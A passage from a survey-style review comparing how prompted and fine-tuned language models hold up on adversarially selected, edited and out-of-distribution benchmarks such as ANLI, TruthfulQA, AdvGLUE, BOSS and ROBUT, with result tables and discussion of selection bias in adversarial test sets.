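The table gives accuracy in percent on MNLI and on each round of ANLI. The BERT and RoBERTa results come from Nie and colleagues. For the prompted models, the GPT-3 results come from Brown and colleagues and the FLAN results from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The FLAN scores are averages over several prompt wordings.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
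|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, also trained on FEVER and ANLI | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa, also trained on FEVER and ANLI | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3, no demonstrations | – | 34.6 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| GPT-3, 50 demonstrations | – | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |
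| FLAN, no demonstrations | 51.1 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |

The first BERT and RoBERTa rows show how much a comparison can depend on which model the questions were written against. The two models had the same task training, and RoBERTa was about 4 points better on MNLI. RoBERTa led by 47.6 points on round 1, which was written against that BERT model. BERT led by 3.5 points on round 2 and 6.7 points on round 3, which were written against other RoBERTa models. The round 2 difference could be chance, since the test has only 1,000 questions, but the round 3 difference is too large for that.

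The groups of RoBERTa models used as adversaries scored only 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, well below chance. Each question needed to fool only the one model picked for that attempt, so the groups could have scored higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

Phang and colleagues saw similar signs when they fine-tuned their 18 models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half were at chance on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance apart from the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large was clearly below chance. They also trained models on SQuAD and tested them on AdversarialQA, which contains reading questions people wrote against BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF. Questions written against stronger models were harder for all models, and somewhat harder still for the model they were written against.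 Only two of the models that these datasets were written against were among the 18, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about collecting questions this way.

### Prompted models on ANLI

GPT-3 was too weak at ANLI for its scores to show whether a prompted model avoids the difficulty of questions selected to fool supervised ones. Five of its six scores in the table are within 4 points of guessing, and only its 40.2% on round 3 with 50 demonstrations is clearly higher. A larger prompted model didn't do much better. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion weights, three times as many as GPT-3, scored 36.6% on round 2 without demonstrations and 39.7% with one.

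On round 3, GPT-3 without any demonstrations beat the RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI by 12 points, only one point more than random guessing would have. This lead isn't evidence that GPT-3 is robust. Selection had pushed RoBERTa below chance, and this kind of selection doesn't affect a model that mostly guesses.

FLAN is a more interesting case because it scored 51.1% on MNLI, well above chance. It scored 3 to 7 points lower on the three ANLI rounds than on MNLI, whereas RoBERTa scored 43 to 69 points lower. On round 3, FLAN beat the BERT model trained on ANLI, by 47.0% to 43.5%. These results would be expected if FLAN's errors were largely unrelated to those of BERT and RoBERTa. But FLAN's MNLI score is low enough that many of its errors there may have been close to guesses, which would also be unrelated to another model's errors. The results, from 2020 to 2022, cannot separate the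 two explanations. A fair test would need a prompted model and a supervised model with similarly high scores before selection.

### Selection against prompted models

ANLI, the rewordings in ROBUT and many of the attacks collected in AdvGLUE, a set of altered language-understanding questions, were written to fool supervised models. These sets should make supervised models look worse in a comparison with prompted ones, and sets selected to fool prompted models should do the opposite.

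For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They ran the questions through the largest GPT-3 several times, with some randomness in its answers, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on GPT-3, for a total of 817.

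On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of the questions when its prompt encouraged accuracy, compared with 94% for a human participant. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on several question-answering datasets, was generally more truthful than the GPT models. This is weak evidence for supervised training, because the questions had been filtered to be hard for GPT-3. The scoring also counted "No comment" as a true answer, and UnifiedQA's answers were the least informative of any model family's. When Lin and colleagues required answers to be both true and informative, the best GPT-3 setting scored 21%, against 87% for the human.

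Lin and colleagues checked whether the errors TruthfulQA tests for were specific to GPT-3. They tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which had not been used to filter the questions, and again found that larger models gave fewer true answers. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did well on these versions, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. These results are good evidence that TruthfulQA captures a real weakness, but weaker evidence that it is neutral between kinds of model, because GPT-J resembles GPT-3 in design and training text and so probably shares many of its errors.

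*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two later GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions than on its filtered ones. This would be expected if filtering against GPT-3 made the questions especially hard for related models, but the filtered questions might also be harder for every model. Finding out would require measuring the same gap in an unrelated model. The researchers also wanted to write new questions matching TruthfulQA, to see whether models had learned the published ones, but they had to leave out the filtered part because the version of GPT-3 used for the filtering was no longer available.

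Newer benchmarks have used stronger prompted models as adversaries. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, was written against answers from GPT-4. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions published in 2025, rejected questions that leading models of 2024 could answer. The low first scores of those models were therefore partly a result of the design. A later model may score higher partly because it was not one of the adversaries.

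### Why researchers still want hard sets

Ordinary test sets eventually stop distinguishing between good models. On the full MNLI test set, the seven best of Phang and colleagues' 18 models scored within 1.7 points of each other. Soon after BERT appeared, researchers needed a harder successor to GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Nie and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of question writing solve this problem by making the test harder as models improve. Le Bras and colleagues say an unfiltered test can also overstate what a model has learned, because the model can score well by using shortcuts.

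Both arguments are sound if the aim is to give future models something difficult to work on. Phang and colleagues also think adversarial test sets can work for evaluation if researchers choose the adversary carefully. Their results show that filtering makes a test harder for most models, not only the adversary. But a selected set can't fairly rank its adversary against other models. This problem especially affects comparisons of prompted and supervised models, because the adversary usually belongs to one of the two groups.

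### Making the comparison fairer

The most direct remedy is to use adversaries from both groups and keep every question that at least one of them misses. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different adversaries or weighting each question by the number of adversaries it is hard for. They warn that AFLite would then need much more computation and would still select a disproportionate share of questions on which people disagree.

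If a single mixed set is impractical, researchers can build one set against a prompted model and another against a supervised model, then report the results separately. In the example of A and B, each model would lose by 50 points on the set built against it, which would make the effect of selection obvious. Winning on both sets would be much stronger evidence that a model is more robust.

Results on the full set should appear next to those on the selected one. In the same example, if both models scored 80% on the full set, readers could see that the gap between 0% and 50% came from the selection. Phang and colleagues also recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a set's difficulty by the adversary's own score.

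A question may also be hard because its official answer is wrong or debatable, which human checks can catch. ANLI's extra checkers removed some of these questions. For TruthfulQA, an outside researcher chose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the official choice on 7. Where people really disagree, Phang and colleagues propose collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of answers, instead of marking only the majority answer as correct. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled ANLI's development questions by the kinds of inference they require. With such labels, researchers can see whether one model's lead comes from a single kind of question that the selection happened to favour.

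Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, combined human and model answers into a single measure called AdvScore. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person or model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ)))

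where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. The score of a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that skilled humans answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above their group's average. δ measures disagreement among the best human answerers, so it lowers the score of ambiguous questions such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct. κ raises the score of questions that separate skill levels well. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a positive value means the questions are harder for models than for people.

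Sung and colleagues calculated the measure for four adversarial datasets, using ten models and 9,347 human responses. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older trivia set called TrickMe scored 0.13. The other two, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, so they were easier for the models than for people. When Sung and colleagues added models in order of release from 2020 to 2024, TrickMe's score fell sharply, and FM2 and Bamboogle were below zero from 2022 onwards. A set that was hard for models when researchers built it may no longer be hard for the models they later compare on it.

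AdvQA also provides some evidence that choosing questions that supervised models get wrong doesn't always favour prompted ones. Its question writers saw live answers from T5 and from small models fine-tuned on SQuAD, yet the 182 questions that passed expert review were still difficult for the prompted models of 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. This may be partly because the experts removed questions that only exploited a quirk of the small models.

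AdvScore is costly because it requires many human answers, including some from experts. It also treats all skilled models as one group, so a question set that is hard mainly for supervised models could still get a high score. Calculating μ separately for prompted and supervised models would show this imbalance, if each group had enough models to estimate its skill.

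## Reworded sentences and unfamiliar passages

Besides HANS, Si and colleagues' 2022 comparison tested the same GPT-3 model, code-davinci-002, on reworded sentences, minimal edits, pairs of questions with scrambled words and reading passages from new sources. Its score fell less than the supervised models' scores every time. Other studies from 2022 and 2023, using different edits and models, found more mixed results.

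GPT-3 was given eight demonstrations for reading comprehension and 16 for the other tests. They were drawn at random from the ordinary training data, so none of them were altered. The main supervised model was a RoBERTa with 123 million weights, about a third the size of the one used for HANS.

| Test | Supervised model | Original | Altered | Drop | GPT-3, original | GPT-3, altered | GPT-3, drop |
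|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | RoBERTa | 91.7 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ contrast set | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
| IMDB contrast set | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| Quoref contrast set | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 86.1 | 77.0 | 9.1 |
| QQP to PAWS | RoBERTa (354M) | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| MRQA | RoBERTa | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 |

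The Quoref and MRQA rows give F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The other rows give accuracy in percent.

### AdvGLUE

The second-largest gap in the table comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a test set built to cause errors in BERT and RoBERTa. It alters sentences from five tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same, whether a sentence answers a question, and, in two datasets, whether one sentence follows from another. About half of its 4,978 examples have changed words, such as a synonym or a deliberate typo ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"). A third have a change to the whole sentence, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition. In one case, adding a random web address to the end of a question about the population of the Dutch Republic changed the models' answer. The rest come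 from sets that people wrote by hand or from templates, including ANLI.

The automatic attacks search for a change that will flip a model's answer. Wang and colleagues ran them against three targets: a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, all trained on the original tasks. They kept an altered sentence only if all three got it wrong, threw out those in which more than 15% of the words had changed, and had people check the rest. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about a tenth of the automatic examples, so most of the attacks had changed the meaning or confused people too.

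Si and colleagues' main baseline is therefore closely related to the adversary models, and some of its 40-point drop probably comes from selection. Their appendix also reports results for two supervised models that were not used to build the set, which allows a rough check. ALBERT fell from 92.2% to 61.6% and DeBERTa from 92.9% to 62.1%, a drop of about 31 points each. GPT-3's drop was still half as large, and its 69.3% on the altered sentences was 7 points above DeBERTa's score. But ALBERT and DeBERTa had the same task training as the adversaries, so comparing GPT-3 with them removes only part of the bias.

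GPT-3's advantage also varied a lot between tasks. On RTE, the smaller of the two inference datasets, its accuracy rose from 83.4% on the original sentences to 87.7% on the altered ones. Misspellings and distractions don't normally make a task easier, so the more likely explanation is that the sentences that passed the filters were a different mix from the originals. On the task of matching sentences to questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4%, slightly below DeBERTa and 6 points below ALBERT.

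### Contrast sets and PAWS

The contrast sets are a fairer test, because Gardner and colleagues' experts wrote their edits without consulting a model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa and GPT-3 also scored within a point of each other on the original questions, so GPT-3's smaller drop can't be due to a low starting score or to questions being selected to fool RoBERTa. This is the cleanest result in Si and colleagues' paper, although the models still differed in size and pre-training, and the contrast sets had been public for two years.

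GPT-3's score barely fell on IMDB film reviews edited to reverse the reviewer's opinion. It fell 9 points on the edited version of Quoref, where a model has to work out which person or thing a phrase refers to. That is a relative drop of 11%, compared with 21% for XLNet, a supervised model from 2019.

PAWS is different because it targets a shortcut in one particular training set, QQP, where questions that share most of their words usually mean the same thing. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words in another order, along the lines of "Can a dog outrun a horse?" and "Can a horse outrun a dog?". BERT scored 40.1% and RoBERTa 39.5%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the shortcut was leading the models to wrong answers. GPT-3 had seen 16 QQP pairs, while the supervised models had trained on hundreds of thousands.

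Prompting alone did not prevent the problem. With the same number of demonstrations, text-davinci-001, an earlier GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, fell from 72.4% on QQP to 42.4% on PAWS. That is hardly better than the supervised models. The robustness of code-davinci-002 must therefore have come at least partly from how OpenAI trained it.

The demonstrations may even have done some harm. With four demonstrations instead of 16, code-davinci-002 scored 5 points lower on QQP but 7 points higher on PAWS, at 80.5%. This would fit with a prompted model picking up a shortcut from its demonstrations, but a single comparison could also reflect which examples were in the prompt.

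### Edits made by a program

A program can also edit test questions by fixed rules, without looking for changes that fool a model. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, used 66 kinds of edit from a toolkit called TextFlint on 21 datasets, for a total of about 116,000 test examples. Their main prompted model was text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series. The table gives its average over three prompts, each with three demonstrations, next to results for two supervised models.

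| Edit | GPT-3.5 | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SQuAD (F1)* | | | |
| Distracting sentence in the passage | 89.6 → 68.0 | 87.1 → 32.5 | 93.7 → 46.4 |
| Question translated into another language and back | 89.6 → 82.1 | 87.1 → 79.4 | 93.6 → 86.3 |
| Words in the question replaced by a language model | 89.6 → 79.9 | 87.1 → 79.4 | 93.6 → 75.8 |
| *MNLI (accuracy, %)* | | | |
| Extra sentence | 72.1 → 41.0 | 84.4 → 55.3 | 91.6 → 71.7 |
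| Number changed | 71.6 → 46.5 | 83.1 → 49.4 | 91.1 → 48.5 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 98.7 → 82.4 | 91.5 → 52.8 | 92.5 → 78.9 |

The results depend heavily on the edit. Adding a distracting sentence lowered GPT-3.5's score on SQuAD by about 22 points and the supervised models' scores by 47 and 55. Rewording questions by translating them into another language and back lowered all three models' scores by between 7 and 8 points. GPT-3.5 was no more robust to this rewording than the supervised models, and DeBERTa still gave better answers.

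Adding a sentence had the opposite effect on MNLI from its effect on SQuAD. GPT-3.5 lost 31 points, falling to 41.0%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. DeBERTa and a large RoBERTa model each lost 20 points, with RoBERTa falling from 90.6% to 71.0%. After correction for guessing, GPT-3.5 lost about 80% of its score and the other two models lost about 34% each. The same thing happened on SNLI, where GPT-3.5 fell from 72.2% to 40.0%.

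When a word is replaced with its opposite, a model's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. On MNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 16 points, far less than BERT's. On SNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 45.4%, while BERT's rose slightly, from 91.6% to 94.8%.

On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, BERT's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 0% when a word was swapped for its opposite, while GPT-3.5's rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Chen and colleagues note that this edit turns pairs that all meant the same into pairs that all differ, so the correct answer is always "same" before the edit and always "different" after it. GPT-3.5 answered "different" for 39% of the pairs before the edit and 69% after it. It noticed many of the edits, which BERT did not, but a good part of its final score came from a tendency to answer "different" whether or not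 the pairs had been edited.

TACRED tests whether a model can recognise how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. Adding a clause lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 22.0 to 20.9 and BERT's from 68.0 to 51.0. GPT-3.5's drop was smaller because its F1 was already low (a floor effect), and BERT's F1 was still more than twice as high after the change.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's performance drops seriously, with average declines of up to 36% in sentence-pair inference and 44% in sentiment analysis. Supervised models sometimes lost as much or more. When laptop reviews were edited to reverse the reviewer's opinion of a particular feature, such as the screen, GPT-3.5 fell from 86.0% to 59.1% and BERT from 83.7% to 46.1%. The best supervised system in that test, a commercial one from Microsoft, fell from 91.8% to 69.7%, a smaller drop than GPT-3.5's.

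### Passages from other sources

Si and colleagues used MRQA, a 2019 competition, to test GPT-3 on unedited questions from new sources. Systems in the competition were trained on six collections of reading questions and tested on six others. The training collections included SQuAD, trivia questions and questions about news articles. The test collections drew on sources including medical articles, film plots, school science textbooks and English exams.

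RoBERTa's F1 fell by 19.5 points from the first group to the second, and GPT-3's fell by 2.6. Stronger supervised systems did better than RoBERTa but did not match GPT-3. D-Net, one of the top systems in the competition, fell from 84.1 to 69.7. T5, which writes its answers, averaged 71.7 on the new collections after training on SQuAD alone. Its original weights stayed frozen, and only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input was trained.

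GPT-3's lead was largest on textbook science, where it scored 84.8 to the T5 model's 66.8. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, the two were within a point of each other. This suggests that knowledge of the subject contributed to GPT-3's lead. The same GPT-3 answered 73.8% of TriviaQA questions without being given a passage, so it could presumably answer some school science questions from memory too.

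Si and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with examples from each new collection. This didn't raise the average, which they report as 77.2 either way, even though the new examples showed the model what kind of question to expect. (The six scores they list for the original demonstrations average 77.9, which makes the result slightly stronger.) They suggest that demonstrations mainly show the model what the task is, and that their source matters less.

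Awadalla and colleagues also used the MRQA collections in their study of over 350 models. Their zero-shot and in-context models lay above the trend for fine-tuned models but had lower SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two had similar averages on the other collections. The prompted model therefore had no accuracy advantage on unfamiliar passages, though it needed no training.

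Among the fine-tuned models, most design and training choices made no visible difference to robustness. Models that read the whole text at once did no better or worse than models that read it from left to right. Larger BERT and GPT-2 models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Adapters and LoRA followed the same trend as full fine-tuning, and so did two training methods designed to improve robustness.

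As Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024, GPT-type models trained to write out the answer got better at SQuAD, but their effective robustness fell. This fits a gradual change from a prompted model to a specialised one. The fall in effective robustness does not necessarily mean that accuracy on the other collections fell. When trained on a few examples, models that wrote the answer were more robust than models that marked it in the passage, which followed the ordinary trend.

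Some datasets did not follow the average pattern. On a newer set of Wikipedia questions, every model scored about as well as on SQuAD, so there was no loss for prompting to prevent. On SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google results, most prompted models had no advantage, and only the large GPT-J and OPT-175B did better than the trend. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that, so a straight line fits their results poorly.

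Awadalla and colleagues mention several limits of their study. They used only SQuAD as the reference dataset, so the pattern might differ for models trained on another dataset. They ran most fine-tuned models once, though repeated runs of RoBERTa gave similar robustness on average. The GPT-type models they trained on a few examples were also larger than the others they trained that way, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and design.

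### Fewer training examples

If models learn shortcuts from training on thousands of examples, a model that needs fewer examples should be more robust. For example, the word "cat" happens to go with the label "contradiction" in SNLI, and a model that never sees "cat" in training can't learn this association. Liu and colleagues tested whether more sample-efficient models, meaning those that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy, also do better on other data. Their experiments used 14 datasets covering sentence-pair inference, sentiment and reading comprehension.

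They found no general link between needing fewer examples and being more robust. Larger BERT models always needed fewer examples, but were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. RoBERTa models pre-trained on more text, up to a billion tokens, also needed fewer examples. They were more robust on average in inference and sentiment but not in reading comprehension, though they did better on medical questions. When there were few examples, fine-tuning with a prompt helped on average, but even then it did not make models trained on MNLI more robust on SNLI.

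This seems to conflict with Awadalla and colleagues' results, but the two studies hardly overlap on prompting. Liu and colleagues used BERT, which fills gaps in a text. They left reading comprehension, the only task Awadalla and colleagues studied, out of their prompting experiments because it doesn't suit such models. They also did not test in-context learning. Their work is good evidence against the general claim that less training data means more robustness, but it offers little evidence about whether a large model with demonstrations in its prompt will cope with a new kind of passage.

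### BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, covered more tasks than Awadalla and colleagues and included prompted models from OpenAI. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three from other sources for testing.

The table compares a fine-tuned model (DeBERTa for named entities, T5 for the other tasks) with text-davinci-003, which was prompted with demonstrations from the training collection. The columns for other sources show the average of the three scores that Yuan and colleagues list separately for each task.

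| Task and training collection | Fine-tuned, same source | Fine-tuned, other sources | GPT-3.5, same source | GPT-3.5, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon reviews) | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Sentence-pair inference (MNLI) | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Named entities (Few-NERD) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
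| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when there is enough training data from the right source, and prompting a large model otherwise. The averages support this for four of the five tasks. The exception is named entity recognition, where a model labels the names of people, places and organisations. On this task, GPT-3.5 scored almost as well on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, but it did worse than the fine-tuned models on both.

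However, the choice of collections favoured the prompted models. To make the benchmark difficult, Yuan and colleagues trained a large T5 on each training collection (or a DeBERTa for named entities), tested it on the candidate test collections and gave priority to those where its score dropped most. For film reviews, for example, they chose a set on which T5 scored 75.2% over one on which it scored 92.7%, partly because the first was also less similar to the training data. They therefore selected against a supervised model, but by whole collections instead of single questions. Four of the fifteen test collections, including ANLI, also contain questions that people or programs had already designed to defeat a model.

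GPT-3.5 beat the fine-tuned model on 9 of the 15 collections, including all four adversarial ones but only 5 of the other 11. A newer prompted model, gpt-3.5-turbo, won on 7 of the 15. The wins were often large, so the averages look better than the counts. On tweets, for instance, text-davinci-003 scored 68.9% and the fine-tuned model 49.9%. But on news articles, the fine-tuned model led by 63.8% to 54.8%.

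Smaller prompted models did much worse. LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, beat the fine-tuned model on only 3 of the 15 collections and could barely label named entities. Yuan and colleagues also tested a T5 with 3 billion weights, both with only an instruction and after fine-tuning, which removes differences in size and pre-training. The instruction-only version did better on just 2 of the 15 collections. One of these was a set of disguised toxic comments, where it scored 75.9%, but it scored only 21.0% on ordinary comments, so it was probably labeling nearly everything toxic. Later T5 versions and GPT models had much more training in following instructions, so this result may not apply to them, but it does show that prompting a model doesn't automatically make it more robust than fine-tuning it.

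BOSS's findings on where demonstrations should come from broadly agree with those of Si and colleagues. Demonstrations from the training collection usually worked at least as well as those from the test collection, except in reading comprehension. Yuan and colleagues suggest that passage length and question style vary more in that task, so examples that resemble the test collection are more informative.

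BOSS also gives reason to be careful with trend lines. For sentiment and named entities, fine-tuned models that did better on the training source also did better on other sources, and the relationship was roughly linear. For sentence-pair inference, it was often V-shaped. As models got better at MNLI, they first got worse at ANLI and then improved. Models that were more accurate on ordinary comments were less accurate on disguised toxic ones. Yuan and colleagues think the models were learning shortcuts such as word overlap. Whatever the cause, effective robustness measured from a straight line would mean little on tests like these last two.

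### Later models and attacks

Researchers have since applied the adversarial method to prompted models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE. They then built a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three openly available models that generate text as the GPT models do. Many of these attacks also worked on the GPT models. One method, developed against Alpaca, succeeded 89.2% of the time against GPT-4 on pairs of questions from QQP. Another, developed against Vicuna, succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 on MNLI.

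These are among the most successful combinations, and their success rates are not comparable with accuracy on a whole test set. They still give context for Si and colleagues' AdvGLUE result, in which GPT-3 did well on sentences that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-3's successors did badly when the sentences had fooled models more like themselves.

Supervised methods have improved too. *SAFT* (2024) reports that its fine-tuning method, which changes only a small part of a model's weights, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the unfamiliar collections in BOSS for all five tasks. The tests included large T5 and DeBERTa models, so such models can exceed their fine-tuned scores from 2023.

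*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still presents BOSS as a notable way to test models on unfamiliar data, with the same collections as in 2023. But the prompted models of 2022 and 2023 are out of date, and their scores can't be carried over to current models. Reusing the old questions with newer models also risks contamination, which Yuan and colleagues could not rule out even for GPT-3.5. They recommend testing on data published after the model's training text was collected.

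## Changed tables, column names and database questions

When a question is about a table, researchers can change the table as well as the wording of the question. They can rename a column, shuffle the rows or split one column into two without changing the correct answer. These changes help compare prompted and supervised models, because a supervised model may have learned where in a table the answers usually are, or that questions usually repeat the column names. The studies described here date from 2021 to 2023, and newer models have since replaced the versions of GPT-3, Codex, ChatGPT and GPT-4 they tested.

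### Ten changes to table questions

*ROBUT*, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, alters questions from three older datasets. WikiTableQuestions requires fairly complex reasoning, WikiSQL mostly requires filtering and simple totals, and SQA breaks complex questions into chains of simpler ones. The benchmark has ten kinds of change:

- Two replace column names, either with synonyms ("runner-up" becomes "second place") or with abbreviations.
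- Five alter the rest of the table. A program shuffles the rows or the columns. Annotators replace a column with equivalent ones ("Score" becomes "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score"), hide a column whose contents follow from another, or add related columns from similar tables.
- Two reword the question, one by changing its key terms and the other by changing its sentence structure.
- The last combines two or three of the other changes.

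Zhao and colleagues report a total of 143,477 pairs of original and altered questions, but the counts in their tables add up to 126,113 altered questions and 12,036 unaltered ones.

Four table models were fine-tuned on the original training questions. TAPAS is a version of BERT with extra inputs that mark each token's row and column. It answers by selecting cells and, when needed, an operation such as counting. TableFormer is a variant of TAPAS. TAPEX and OmniTab are built on BART and write out their answers, and OmniTab had extra pre-training on questions about tables. GPT-3 was prompted with two demonstrations, each with a short piece of reasoning before the answer.

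The table shows results on WikiTableQuestions for GPT-3 and two of the supervised models. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the change, then retained accuracy, all in percent.

| Change | TableFormer | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column names: synonyms | 47.0 → 41.1 (83.2) | 58.5 → 54.0 (88.0) | 41.7 → 39.9 (90.7) |
| Column names: abbreviations | 45.3 → 37.1 (76.9) | 54.8 → 52.0 (89.5) | 41.5 → 39.2 (93.8) |
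| Rows shuffled | 51.0 → 50.9 (97.0) | 60.6 → 51.2 (77.8) | 42.9 → 38.5 (90.2) |
| Columns shuffled | 51.2 → 51.0 (99.1) | 58.4 → 56.0 (89.2) | 40.9 → 40.0 (93.3) |
| Column replaced by equivalents | 52.5 → 45.0 (74.8) | 64.5 → 52.9 (74.7) | 43.1 → 37.4 (81.4) |
| Column hidden | 51.0 → 47.7 (87.2) | 60.4 → 58.0 (94.9) | 42.4 → 41.9 (97.0) |
| Columns added | 51.9 → 48.7 (83.5) | 61.6 → 57.2 (84.8) | 41.3 → 36.8 (85.6) |
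| Question: key terms reworded | 49.5 → 42.7 (78.5) | 58.0 → 54.1 (86.8) | 41.2 → 40.3 (93.7) |
| Question: sentence reworded | 49.6 → 44.0 (77.1) | 58.2 → 55.4 (87.0) | 41.0 → 40.5 (94.2) |
| Combination | 47.6 → 35.3 (63.4) | 54.5 → 43.2 (74.0) | 37.4 → 30.6 (83.2) |

(Zhao and colleagues print OmniTab's first score in the last row as 64.5. That must be a misprint, because 74.0% of 64.5 is already more than 43.2. Their stated drop of 11.3 points implies 54.5.)

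GPT-3 had the highest retained accuracy of the five models on seven of the ten changes, but OmniTab gave the most correct answers after every change. When sentences were reworded, for example, OmniTab's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 55.4%. Out of every 100 questions, it went from right to wrong on about 7.6 and from wrong to right on 4.8. GPT-3 went from right to wrong on only about 2.4 and from wrong to right on 1.9, so its accuracy hardly moved from 41.0%. It was much more consistent than OmniTab but still about 15 points less accurate.

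GPT-3's figures are also less certain because it was tested on only 200 questions per change. Its retained accuracy of 94.2% has a 95% interval of roughly 5 points either way. The sample is large enough to distinguish this from OmniTab's 87.0%, which is based on about 1,400 originally correct answers, but too small to confirm smaller differences, such as 85.6% against 84.8% when columns were added.

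### Where GPT-3's lead is largest

The prompted model, GPT-3, did best on the reworded questions in WikiSQL. When annotators changed key terms, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.2%, while OmniTab's fell from 84.7% to 64.3%. GPT-3 was also more accurate on reworded sentences, by 72.6% to 70.1%, although a difference that small could be chance.

But the annotators wrote these rewordings against the supervised model TaBERT, so the comparison somewhat favours GPT-3. We can't tell how much of GPT-3's lead this explains, because Zhao and colleagues did not collect a matching set against GPT-3.

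The tests that changed the tables themselves left out TaBERT, and GPT-3's results on them were more mixed. It handled new column names well in all three datasets. Replacing a column with equivalent ones was the hardest change in WikiSQL and SQA, and GPT-3 had no clear advantage on it. Its retained accuracy was 56.4% in WikiSQL, where the four supervised models ranged from 56.4% to 58.8%, and 60.8% in SQA, between TAPEX at 58.9% and TAPAS at 62.1%. Models need to understand the data to notice that a "Score" column has become two columns, and prompting did not help much with that.

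### Row order and TableFormer

Zhao and colleagues noticed that answers in WikiTableQuestions often depend on the first three or last two rows of the table, probably because those rows caught the question writers' attention. A supervised model can learn to favour them. Shuffling the rows breaks this shortcut, and it cost TAPEX 11.2 points and OmniTab 9.4. (Zhao and colleagues left out questions such as which region comes last in the table, whose answers really do change.)

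TableFormer changes the model's architecture to address sensitivity to row and column order. TAPAS includes row and column numbers in its inputs, so it can learn to treat a cell differently because it is in row 1. TableFormer instead modifies attention, the calculation in transformer models of how much each token should influence every other token. It adds a learned number to the attention between two tokens that depends on their relation in the table, such as whether they are in the same column. Shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change these relations.

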